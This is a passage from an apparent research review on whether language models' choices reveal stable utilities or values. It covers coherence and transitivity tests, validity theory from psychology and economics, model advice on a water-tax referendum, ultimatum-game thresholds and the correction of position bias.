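Buchanan and Foster approach utility from the other direction, with a proof that softmax is exactly a random utility model. Each token i has a random utility

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ is its logit, τ is the temperature and εᵢ is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. If the model always picked the token with the highest total, its choice probabilities would be the softmax probabilities. The proof fixes the noise for one token, multiplies the probabilities that every other token has a lower total, and averages over the noise. The integral works out to the softmax formula, with no approximation.

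The equivalence holds for any list of positive probabilities, because setting each uᵢ to τ times the logarithm of the probability of token i makes softmax return that list. Every such distribution over answers to a single prompt therefore has a random utility representation, so finding one is no evidence that the model has a utility.

A stable utility has to fit several prompts at once. Suppose a model chooses between the same two options under two wordings, and the log odds of choosing the first option are +0.8 (69%) under one wording and −0.3 (43%) under the other. Each result has a random utility representation on its own, with a utility difference of +0.8 or −0.3, but no single utility difference can fit both because it would have to be both positive and negative.

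A stable utility could be defended in three ways. The first is to let the factor that converts utility into logits differ between wordings. This would reconcile +0.8 with +0.3, but not with −0.3, because a positive factor can't change the sign. The second is to treat the two wordings as different options, but then the utility would no longer predict anything about a new wording. The third is to assume that the wordings add opposite biases of 0.55 to a true difference of +0.25. This is reasonable if there is independent evidence that the biases cancel, as there may be when only the order of the options changes. Without such evidence, +0.25 is only the average of the two results. Sampling error could also explain the conflict if each percentage came from only ten answers, but not if the researcher read the probabilities directly from the model.

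The ranking within a single prompt is transitive by construction, as Buchanan and Foster point out, so their experiments compare answers across prompts.

### Twelve models choosing investments

The tests covered seven models with open internals and five proprietary ones, all answering without reasoning. Each question offered two portfolios, described only by an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. Most of the tests averaged over both orders of the portfolios to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

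They also estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent and σ the standard deviation. A positive β means that the model is risk averse. Another parameter, κ, is the number of logits by which the model's preference increases for each unit of utility. The table shows the results for transitivity and IIA, where 1 is a perfect score, and the estimates of κ and β.

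| Model | Transitivity | IIA | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
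| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

Every model had a perfect monotonicity score, meaning it always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over the alternative. This is the easiest test because it involves no trade-off between return and risk. Transitivity is a harder test, but most models still scored above 0.95. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. The researchers had to estimate its probabilities from 25 answers per question, so some of its cycles may be chance reversals between portfolios that it valued almost equally.

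For the IIA test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds between the original two, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a change of about 17%. These scores depend on κ, because a model whose logits barely respond to anything will also barely respond to an irrelevant option. Dividing the change in log odds by κ gives a rough equivalent in expected return. On that scale, Llama looks less stable than Gemma, since the irrelevant portfolio shifts Llama's comparison by about 4 percentage points and Gemma's by just under 2. Gemini's high score despite a large κ suggests that real differences between models remain, but the IIA scores don't measure them directly.

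All twelve models were risk averse, and β varied by a factor of almost four. A portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation has the same utility as one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation when β is about 0.0057. Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.003, would take the riskier portfolio, and Ministral, with 0.011, would take the safer one.

These differences between models would be more informative if β were stable within each model. When the researchers reworded the question, Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.0091 under the original wording, 0.0058 under a more neutral one and 0.0002 when the portfolios appeared in a compact list. Llama would therefore choose the safer portfolio under the first wording, be almost indifferent under the second and choose the riskier one under the third. Its choices were coherent under each wording, with perfect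 monotonicity scores and transitivity scores of at least 0.979, but they followed different utilities.

### Installing a utility by training

Buchanan and Foster then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular attitudes to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the utility difference under a target β, multiplied it by κ, and adjusted the model's weights to bring the gap between its logits closer to the result. One copy had a target of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On portfolio pairs held out of training, the estimates of β were 0.000087 for the first copy and 0.004560 for the second. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from its estimate. These differences are tiny compared with the difference between the two copies.

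This experiment is a useful check on the method, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance and their estimator came close to it. It is weaker evidence about the other eleven models, because nobody knows whether each has a single β. The training also penalised the model for favouring a position, producing cycles and changing its odds when a worse portfolio appeared, all of which the researchers later tested for. Even so, the copy with the higher target had cycles in 5 of 120 triples.

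Training also confirmed that IIA scores depend on the strength of the responses. The researchers trained otherwise identical copies with the same target attitude to risk (β = 0.0001) and with κ set to 1, 2 and 4. The IIA score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496 as κ increased.

### From coherence to values

Results like these suggest an argument that a language model has values:

1. The model's choices are coherent.
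2. Coherent choices can be described by a utility function.
3. That function is the model's own and guides its choices.
4. A system guided by its own utility function has values.

The choices are coherent to a degree. Cycles are rare in large models, but irrelevant options often change the odds, and at least one model's attitude to risk changed with each wording. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites later stress tests that found substantial incoherence and describes the strength of the finding in *Utility Engineering* as contested. Humans are incoherent too, and economists still find utility functions useful for predicting what people buy. A utility function could also be a useful approximation of a model's choices, but its errors would have to be small in the situations where someone wants to use it.

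In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that links coherence to a utility function for choices made under a budget. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars each day. On Monday apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each day the other day's basket would have cost only 8 dollars, so each basket seems better than the other. Afriat showed that if the choices contain no contradiction of this kind, including one that runs through a longer chain, some utility function fits all of them. Otherwise, only trivial functions fit, such as one that gives every basket the same utility.

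Economists also measure how serious a contradiction is by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. In this example they would have to shrink them to 80%, which gives a score of 0.8. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than those of human subjects, although the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the theory assumes a single agent who chooses from explicit budgets, whereas these tests of language models treat a prompt as the budget and generated text as the purchase.

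Afriat's theorem establishes that a utility function exists, but that function need not be what produced the choices, as with the one-line program that prints Yes at 20 dollars. Consider a program that always picks the option whose description comes first in the alphabet. Its ranking is complete and transitive, and adding an option never changes how it ranks the others. Its utility function will predict its choices perfectly while the descriptions stay the same, but rewording them can change their alphabetical order and make the predictions wrong.

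A language model can also express different utilities when it plays different characters. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. It is implausible that Llama holds all of these values. The utilities it expresses when it isn't told to play a character could be its own, or they could belong to the helpful assistant, another character that its developers trained it to play.

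Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that the utilities are more than a description of a model's choices. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict the utility of an outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This makes it unlikely that the models follow a purely superficial rule like alphabetical order. But a model that understands text would probably represent how good an outcome is for people even if this information didn't determine its choices. To show that it does determine them, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the choices change too, or test whether the fitted utilities predict the model's behavior in other tasks.

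Whether a utility that guides choices amounts to values depends partly on what "values" means. If having values requires caring about something, no test of choices can show that a system has them. But if values are whatever consistently directs a system's decisions, a utility shown to do so counts as values. The second meaning is often enough for AI safety, since a system that reliably acts on a bad objective is dangerous whether or not it cares about anything. Under either meaning, coherent answers to a questionnaire leave the hardest step unproved, because they don't show that a system cares about anything or that the utility directs its decisions.

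### Coherence as a training target

Andrews proposes using the axioms for training as well as testing. By theorems such as Afriat's, a utility function can describe a set of choices exactly when those choices satisfy the axioms. A developer can therefore give a model artificial choice problems with no labeled answers, calculate how far its choices are from satisfying the axioms, and train it to reduce this distance.

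He describes penalties of this kind for three types of coherence. The first applies to probabilities. If a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain, someone can sell it bets on both and profit whether or not it rains. The penalty is the size of that guaranteed profit. The second is based on the budget score described above. The third tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility for money can together explain a model's investments when the payoffs depend on uncertain events. As far as he knows, nobody has run that test on a language model.

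Coherence is much weaker evidence about where a model's objectives came from once developers train for it. The coherence reported in *Utility Engineering* was surprising because, as far as anyone knew, nobody had trained the models for it, and the researchers took it as a sign that value systems had emerged on their own. A model penalised for every cycle in its preferences would have few cycles wherever its objectives came from. Testing it on kinds of choices that the training left out would be more informative.

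Coherence would still help predict what the model will do. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways during training and counting it as a violation when the model's answers disagree. If this worked, the model would give the same advice under different wordings, and one set of utilities would fit its answers better than before. The training would have created a stable utility rather than discovered one, but users could still rely on it. He also suggests giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers should agree across roles. A model trained this way could be coherent within every role and still have a different utility in each.

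The penalties also do not determine what the utility function favors. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and its objective were both terrible. As a small example, the two trained copies of Llama both had perfect monotonicity and few or no cycles, but the researchers had chosen a target β for one that was 45 times the other's.

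## Whether thresholds move when they should

Even perfectly coherent choices don't establish what an advice threshold measures. Psychologists call this a question of validity and have debated it for decades, because they also study properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. Economists have a similar problem when they try to value a clean river, which has no market price.

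### Reliability and validity

Suppose again that an assistant has a threshold of 20 dollars for an hour's wait. The threshold is reliable if a second run of the same price ladder also gives about 20 dollars. Reliability is easy to check in a language model, because a researcher can repeat the question hundreds of times without the model remembering its earlier answers. But an assistant that says Yes to everything also gives perfectly repeatable results, and those results don't measure how it values waiting. Schimmack makes the same point about psychological tests in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, arguing that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

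For content validity, the prompt should describe the wait, the payment and the decision clearly, and it should not turn into a question about something else. The waiting-time prompt may have become a different question for the models that described free money as suspicious.

Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with a more direct indicator of the same property. If the assistant regularly accepted real offers of 12 dollars, its 20-dollar threshold would have poor criterion validity. Most threshold studies have no records of real choices to compare with their thresholds.

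Construct validity is the degree to which the threshold tracks the property it is supposed to measure, here the value of the user's time. Convergent evidence for it is agreement between different measures of the same property. For example, the threshold should agree with a directly stated minimum payment. Theoretical evidence is that the threshold moves as a theory of the property predicts. For example, it should be higher for a two-hour wait than for a shorter one.

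### Must the utility exist?

The term "construct validity" comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, set out the idea in detail. Psychologists already knew how to check a test against a criterion. For example, an employer may well care about what a block test predicts, even without caring whether applicants can manipulate blocks. Cronbach and Meehl were interested in properties for which no criterion is fully adequate.

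In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. The researcher then needs other evidence. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

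Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a property to other properties and to observations. A network for the value of waiting time might predict that the threshold rises with the length of the wait, falls when the waiting room is comfortable and stays the same when the options change places. A stable threshold can therefore count for or against an interpretation, depending on the network. It would be encouraging if the threshold stayed at 20 dollars under every wording, but if it also stayed there for every length of wait, that would count against interpreting it as the value of waiting time.

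Suppose the threshold fails to rise when the waiting room has no chairs. Cronbach and Meehl describe three possible explanations for such a failure: the threshold doesn't measure the value of waiting time, the theory is wrong about what makes waiting unpleasant, or the experiment was faulty. A researcher who revises the theory to fit the result must test the revision on fresh data. Cronbach and Meehl also argue that researchers validate an inference drawn from a test, not the test itself. A threshold could therefore be useful for predicting the assistant's advice on similar offers even if it is a bad basis for inferring what the assistant values.

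*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler and more demanding definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. On this view, correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. Sunburn cases rise and fall with ice cream sales but don't measure them, because buying ice cream doesn't cause sunburn.

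The two views lead to different research on a model's utility. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl can accept a utility as long as its predictions remain correct and varied, even if no one has located it inside the model. Borsboom and colleagues require that the model contain something that amounts to a valuation of waiting against money, and that a different valuation cause a different threshold. They want researchers to study the process by which the attribute affects the scores.

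Researchers can change a model's attributes by retraining it, which psychologists can rarely do with people. Buchanan and Foster came close to a causal test when they trained two copies of Llama to have different attitudes to risk and recovered the difference from the copies' choices. However, they trained the same logits that they later measured, so their result shows that the estimator detects a disposition to choose in a certain way but is weaker evidence of an attitude behind that disposition.

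### Prices for things that nobody sells

Economists who value rivers and wildlife rarely have a criterion either, so they rely heavily on theoretical predictions. In a typical survey, described in *Getting off the ladder*, Michigan households vote for or against a plan that would change the quality of the state's lakes and rivers at a cost to each household. The cost and the change in quality vary across the sample, and economists use the votes to estimate how much income a household would give up for cleaner water.

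Nobody knows the true figure, but any figure is suspect if the answers behind it don't follow certain patterns. Support should fall as the cost rises, and people with higher incomes should generally be willing to pay more. The value also should not fall when the plan keeps all its benefits and adds another, which economists check with a scope test. In *Non-use Economic Values for Little-Known Aquatic Species at Risk*, respondents would pay an average of 20.59 Canadian dollars a year to help a river fish called the channel darter, and 77.50 to help three river species including the darter. These answers pass the scope test, although both figures could still be far too high.

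### Six models advise on a water tax

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these tests to language models. They used a survey that Kling and other economists had run in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. The survey rated water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation, and asked people to vote on policies funded by an annual household tax for five years.

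The survey's designers worked on its content validity. They avoided technical terms and worked with ecologists and graphic artists on six illustrated cards, one for each level, according to a news article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Alexander and Kling gave the models the survey's text, including the level labels, a table summarising the policy and the referendum question. They left out the scale's published name to make it less likely that a model would recall the study. The human respondents had not seen the name either.

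The prompt told each model that it was advising a four-person household with a stated income. The model could reason freely but had to end with a Yes or No vote. Nine scenarios combined three improvements with three regions. The first improvement raised every area by one level, the second raised all areas below Level 2 to Level 2, and the third raised all areas below Level 3 to Level 3. The policy covered the household's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, or the whole study region, which contained the home and was about 25 times larger. Each of the six models voted ten times on every combination of scenario, income ($35,000, $75,000 or $200,000) and tax (ten levels from $20 to $3,000), for a total of 2,700 votes per model. Only two of the 16,200 votes were unreadable.

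Alexander and Kling defined willingness to pay as the first tax at which fewer than half of the votes were Yes. They also fitted logistic curves, with a penalty to handle perfect separation. The first round of the experiment was exploratory, but they recorded their predictions about income and the whole region before running the second.

Two models failed the simplest test by voting Yes almost regardless of the tax. When household income was $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted Yes in all 600 first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, or $15,000 over the five years. GPT-4o mini still voted Yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the policy covered the distant watershed, but voted Yes at almost any price when it covered the household's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, clearly voted Yes less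 often as the tax rose, with 0% and 8% Yes votes at the highest tax.

Haiku's 600 identical votes are perfectly consistent but show no threshold, and they may reflect a habit of saying Yes. The prompt always listed No first, and Alexander and Kling did not swap the order. They acknowledge that a bias towards the wording or position of Yes could explain the flat curves, and they plan to run the swap. In models whose Yes votes do decline within the tested range, such a bias would mostly shift the threshold. Haiku must have been somewhat sensitive to the tax, because it had at least one threshold below $3,000 when the income was $35,000.

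### Scope and income

The improvement to Level 2 includes everything in the improvement to Level 3, so it should be worth at least as much. This held in every scored comparison except one for Haiku, where the difference was within the noise. Willingness to pay was also lower for the distant watershed than for the household's own in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score.

The models differed most on the test of whether the whole region was worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed each time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed in five of eight comparisons, four of them at the lowest income. In the clearest case, the fitted curves put Sonnet 4.5's willingness to pay for the Level 3 improvement at $1,620 for the home watershed and $919 for the whole region. GPT-4o's failures were not statistically significant when the researchers used the fitted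 curves.

In 69 scored comparisons, willingness to pay never fell as income rose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at an income of $200,000 many thresholds lay above the highest tax tested. If a threshold rises from $1,500 to somewhere above $3,000, the model passes, however extreme the true figure is.

The size of the income effect was less plausible. Economists measure it with an elasticity, which is 1 when willingness to pay rises in proportion to income. For Sonnet 5 and Terra, the elasticities between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000 ranged from 1.0 to 2.2. At 1.0, willingness to pay slightly more than doubles, and at 2.2 it grows more than fivefold. Studies of people usually find elasticities well below 1.

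### Other measures of the same value

Convergent validity was the models' weakest point. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, with an income of $100,000. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet in the referendum, with a lower income, Haiku always advised paying $3,000 and GPT-4o mini nearly always did. A household that followed Haiku's stated maximum would turn down a tax that Haiku would advise accepting if asked about it directly. People's answers also depend on the format, but here only the question about the maximum gives a usable figure.

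The open-ended figures were unstable too. When the researchers let the models reason before naming a sum, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high as without reasoning, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. It is therefore hard to treat either set of answers as the value that the referendum did not reveal.

The original survey provides another comparison. The table gives the fitted estimates at $75,000, in dollars per year.

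| Region | Improvement | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home watershed | One level | 1,155 | 1,623 | 316 |
| Home watershed | To Level 2 | 1,808 | above 3,000 | 492 |
| Home watershed | To Level 3 | 1,220 | 1,184 | 217 |
| Distant watershed | One level | 462 | 925 | 165 |
| Distant watershed | To Level 2 | 651 | 801 | 225 |
| Distant watershed | To Level 3 | 485 | 541 | 95 |
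| Whole region | One level | 1,463 | 2,066 | 300 |
| Whole region | To Level 2 | 1,753 | above 3,000 | 463 |
| Whole region | To Level 3 | 1,058 | 1,747 | 207 |

On average, Sonnet 5's estimates are about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. The relative values are more similar. People and Sonnet 5 both valued the improvement to Level 2 most in every region, and both valued the distant watershed at most half as much as the home watershed, except for one human figure slightly above half. These numbers are better evidence of which policy a model favours than of how much it values clean water.

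Alexander and Kling, like Reusens and colleagues in their hotel study, use the human figures only for comparison, because people's stated values are uncertain too. But a household that followed Terra's advice would accept taxes several times higher than similar households said they would pay, and the scope and income tests would not reveal this.

### Passing with a rule of thumb

Alexander and Kling warn that a model could pass by applying a learned rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. For example, a program could ignore how clean the water would become and advise paying up to 2% of income for any policy covering the home watershed and 1% for any other. At an income of $75,000, its thresholds would be $1,500 and $750. Its votes would switch from Yes to No as the tax rises, and its thresholds would rise with income and fall with distance. It would also pass the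 other two scope tests, which require only that the larger policy not be worth less.

Sonnet 5 doesn't follow this exact rule, since it valued the Level 2 improvement in the home watershed about 50% more than the Level 3 one. Elasticities above 1 also don't fit a fixed share of income. But a slightly more complicated rule could reproduce both results. The models may also have learned what the tests require, since their training text probably includes research on such surveys. A scope test with exact predictions would be harder to pass by following a rule. For example, a researcher could ask a model to value two improvements separately and then together, and check whether the combined value was consistent with the separate ones.

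Alexander and Kling also point out that they studied one survey and one good, and that ten votes per tax level leave individual comparisons noisy. Sonnet 5 and Terra were available only under undated names, so the model behind a name could have changed in the week between the two rounds, which could affect some of the comparisons between regions at $75,000. The comparisons at $35,000, which the researchers ran on the same day, gave the same verdicts.

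### Errors in advisers and respondents

Alexander and Kling presented the models as advisers partly because they think this makes the tests stricter. They argue that an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake, whereas a person who offers less for a larger improvement may just have cognitive limits.

This is convincing when the larger policy is at least as good for the household. Sonnet 4.5's estimates imply that at a tax of $1,200 it would usually recommend improving the home watershed but not the whole region, which includes that watershed. If the first recommendation is right, the second must be wrong, because the household would get the same local benefit at the same price. The test doesn't show which recommendation to change, though, and $1,200 may be too much for either policy.

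The argument also assumes that the adviser believes the policy will work as described. A model might expect a programme covering an area 25 times larger to achieve less in each place, which would give it a reason to recommend a lower tax. The threshold's failure to move as expected would then reflect the model's doubts about the policy rather than how much it values the results. A researcher could test this by asking the model how likely each policy is to succeed.

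Calling the failure an error also doesn't explain its cause. A model might overreact to the word "local" or lose track of which area contains which, and a human adviser can have cognitive limits too. We should expect different things of advisers and respondents, but that doesn't explain how either arrives at an answer. The people in the original survey came close to the same failure. Their mean values for the whole region were slightly below those for the home watershed for all three improvements, although each gap was about one standard error or less, and the home watersheds varied in size. If a model learned its answers from people who barely respond to the size of a region, its failures may have the same cause as theirs.

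$919 and $1,620 can't both measure how much the household should value the water, given a policy that works as described. This is true whether we call the failure a mistake or a strange preference.

### A threshold that payoffs should move

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) includes a test in which theory predicts where the threshold should be, as well as which way it should move. The test uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who wants only points should accept any positive offer, but people tend to reject offers below about a third.

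In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. A responder who wants only points should reject 37, accept 45 and be indifferent at 40. A model that has memorised the human result would still switch from rejecting to accepting at about a third. To tell these apart, Bin Tareaf presented twelve models with fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, repeating each 20 times in both versions of the game. The fixed offers matter because in the original design the models also made the offers, and most responders never faced one between 30 and 40.

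Only R1-Distill had the threshold that the new payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted those of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf classifies the thresholds of two other models as moving part of the way, Qwen3-14B's from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 33 to 40. The second classification is puzzling, since 40 is not short of the required threshold. Two models' thresholds moved the wrong way, including Qwen2.5-14B's, which fell from 33 to 10, and three models' thresholds did not move.

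Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the normal game. In the altered one it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. This cutoff is close to the human threshold, and Bin Tareaf interprets it as a memorised boundary. The last three models had no identifiable threshold in the altered game. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

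An average rejection rate would hide most of these differences. A model that rejects everything makes the profitable choice for every offer below 40, so it can seem to follow the payoffs. The models tested were small, open-weight ones that run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf does not claim that the results apply to frontier models. Only R1-Distill was trained for reasoning, so the evidence for reasoning's apparent benefit comes from one model, which completed only part of the wider set of experiments. The models were also playing for their own points, whereas an adviser is supposed to pursue someone else's interests.

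### Incentives and preferences

Bin Tareaf concludes that only a threshold that moves with the incentive is evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes. This is too strong as a general rule, because a responder might care about something other than its own points. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting always produces 100 points in total, and rejecting produces 40. A responder who wanted the largest total would accept every offer, as Qwen3-8B did. That is probably not why Qwen3-8B did so, but its acceptances alone can't rule that out. Similarly, an assistant that advises against a painful shock at any payment may have a very firm preference.

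The narrower claim that a model trades waiting time against money at 20 dollars an hour can be true only if the model's advice changes with the payment.

But responding to incentives is not enough to show that a model has a preference. A program that picks the larger of the offer and the payment for rejecting it would match R1-Distill's best performance, and R1-Distill may likewise have treated the game as an arithmetic problem. That ability would be useful in an adviser, but the model might apply it only when the prompt looks like a game with points. To show a preference, the same trade-off would have to appear in other settings, including some where the profitable answer is less obvious.

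Even then, the definition proposed by Borsboom and colleagues would require a different kind of experiment. Raising the reward for rejection from 0 to 40 changes the question, and a threshold that moves in response is evidence that the model takes the reward into account. To test whether the threshold measures a value, a researcher would have to keep the question fixed, change how much the model values points, and see whether the threshold moves.

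## Changes in wording, order and answer options

Description invariance requires that choices stay the same when the same options are reworded or reordered. An advice threshold that measures a value should move when the stakes change, but not when only their presentation changes.

Testing whether advice thresholds measure stable utilities requires judging which changes to a prompt alter the options. Twenty dollars for an hour's wait is clearly the same offer whether the prompt lists it first or second, and whether it is labelled A or B. Changes that add facts, for example that the user is missing a paid shift, clearly alter the options.

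Many changes are harder to classify. A doctor who says that 40% of patients don't recover reports the same recovery rate as one who says that 60% do, but may sound more worried about the treatment. An existing policy and a proposed one can have the same effects, but only the proposed one requires a change. Translating the waiting-time prompt into Japanese doesn't change the sum or the hour, but it suggests that the user lives in Japan, where wages and prices may differ.

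### How a bias moves a threshold

Suppose a model tends to say Yes regardless of the question, and this tendency adds c to the log odds of a Yes. When the assistant advises on paying t dollars, the log odds become α + c − βt, which is zero at

t = (α + c)/β = α/β + c/β

The bias therefore raises the threshold by c/β. If the user receives the money instead of paying it, the threshold falls by the same amount.

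If a model's threshold without bias is 1,500 dollars, a bias of c = 0.5 raises the chance of a Yes at that price from 50% to 62%. This bias raises the threshold by 250 dollars if β is 0.002, but by only 25 dollars if β is 0.02, because a small price increase then outweighs it. Two models with these slopes would look equally biased if asked only about a price of 1,500 dollars. Lowering the temperature doesn't change either shift, since for one-word answers it multiplies c and β by the same number.

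### Swapping the options

Language models often favour an option because of its position or label. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting each pair of portfolios twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time. Let Δu be the log odds of A against B in the original presentation, and Δu_mirror the log odds of A against B after the swap. The corrected gap is

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu_mirror)

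Suppose a model prefers one portfolio by v and has a bias of b towards whichever option is A. The gap is b + v when the preferred portfolio is A and b − v when it is B, so half the difference between the two gaps is v. With gaps of 1.4 and 0.6, the corrected gap v is 0.4 and the bias is 1.0. The model answers A 80% of the time before the swap and 65% after it, so its preference seems to reverse. Without the bias, it would choose the same portfolio about 60% of the time in both presentations.

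The correction assumes that the bias is additive in the log odds and has the same size before and after the swap. If the bias were 1.4 before the swap and 0.6 after it, a model with no preference between the portfolios would produce the same two gaps. The gaps alone can't show whether the bias changed, because any two gaps match some choice of v and b exactly.

Buchanan and Foster found that the bias varies between pairs of portfolios. For Qwen 3 8B, it averaged 0.3 towards the first option on the pairs they chose for their main estimates, but about 1.0 towards the second option on pairs they drew at random. Subtracting one fixed bias from every answer would therefore correct some answers wrongly. Swapping the options still corrects for the bias if it is the same in both orders of a given pair.

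They also tested for position bias directly by having models choose between each of 170 portfolios and an exact copy of it. A model scores 1 if it gives both labels the same probability and 0 if it puts all the probability on one label. Scores ranged from 0.000 for Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, a split of about 58% to 42%. GPT-4o scored 0.009.

The table compares these scores with the average bias between different portfolios for the seven models with open internals. The third column is the approximate size of the bias that would produce each score. The last column is the average bias divided by κ, the change in log odds for each percentage point of return. This is the c/β calculation with return in place of dollars.

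| Model | Score, identical portfolios | Bias implied by score | Average bias, different portfolios | Average bias in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 7.7 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 4.9 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | above 10 | −0.57 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 3.1 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
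| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.9 | 0.59 | 3.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, even though its average bias is the largest of any model, equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of return. Gemma 4 has the worst score, but its average bias is equivalent to only 0.4 percentage points. Llama appears unbiased when the options differ only in position because its logits barely respond to anything.

### Position bias as indifference

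Mazeika and colleagues, who also averaged over both orders, argue that order effects can be a model's way of expressing indifference rather than a defect. In their view, a model forced to choose between two outcomes it values equally still has to give an answer, and it may always choose option A, as a person might. Averaging over both orders then gives each outcome 50%, which is the right result when the model is indifferent.

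Buchanan and Foster provide some support for this. They counted how often a model chose the same label in both presentations, which means position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. However, a constant bias would also decide more choices as the options got closer in value, so this pattern doesn't settle the dispute.

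In five of the seven models, position bias was at least three times as large for identical portfolios as for different ones. We would expect this if position mainly broke ties, whereas a constant bias would be equally large in both cases. Gemma 2 doesn't fit this explanation, since its bias was smaller for identical portfolios. The averages for different portfolios may also understate the bias, because biases in opposite directions can partly cancel.

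Buchanan and Foster conclude that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Their figure of 14% for real trade-offs contradicts this. A model's indifference can also be a defect in an adviser. Suppose an assistant advises on paying to skip an hour's wait, with α at 10, β at 0.5 and a bias of 1 towards the answer listed first. Its threshold is 22 dollars with Yes first and 18 with No first, so between those prices the advice depends on the order of the answers. If the price is 21 dollars, a user who would rather pay than wait gets the right advice only when Yes comes first.

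If this is a bias, the model values the hour at 20 dollars and each threshold is off by 2 dollars. If it expresses indifference, the model treats every price from 18 to 22 dollars as about as good as waiting. Adding "no preference" to the allowed answers could distinguish the two explanations. An indifferent model should choose it often throughout that range, whereas a model with a definite value of 20 dollars should choose it only very close to 20.

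### Forced choices and neutral answers

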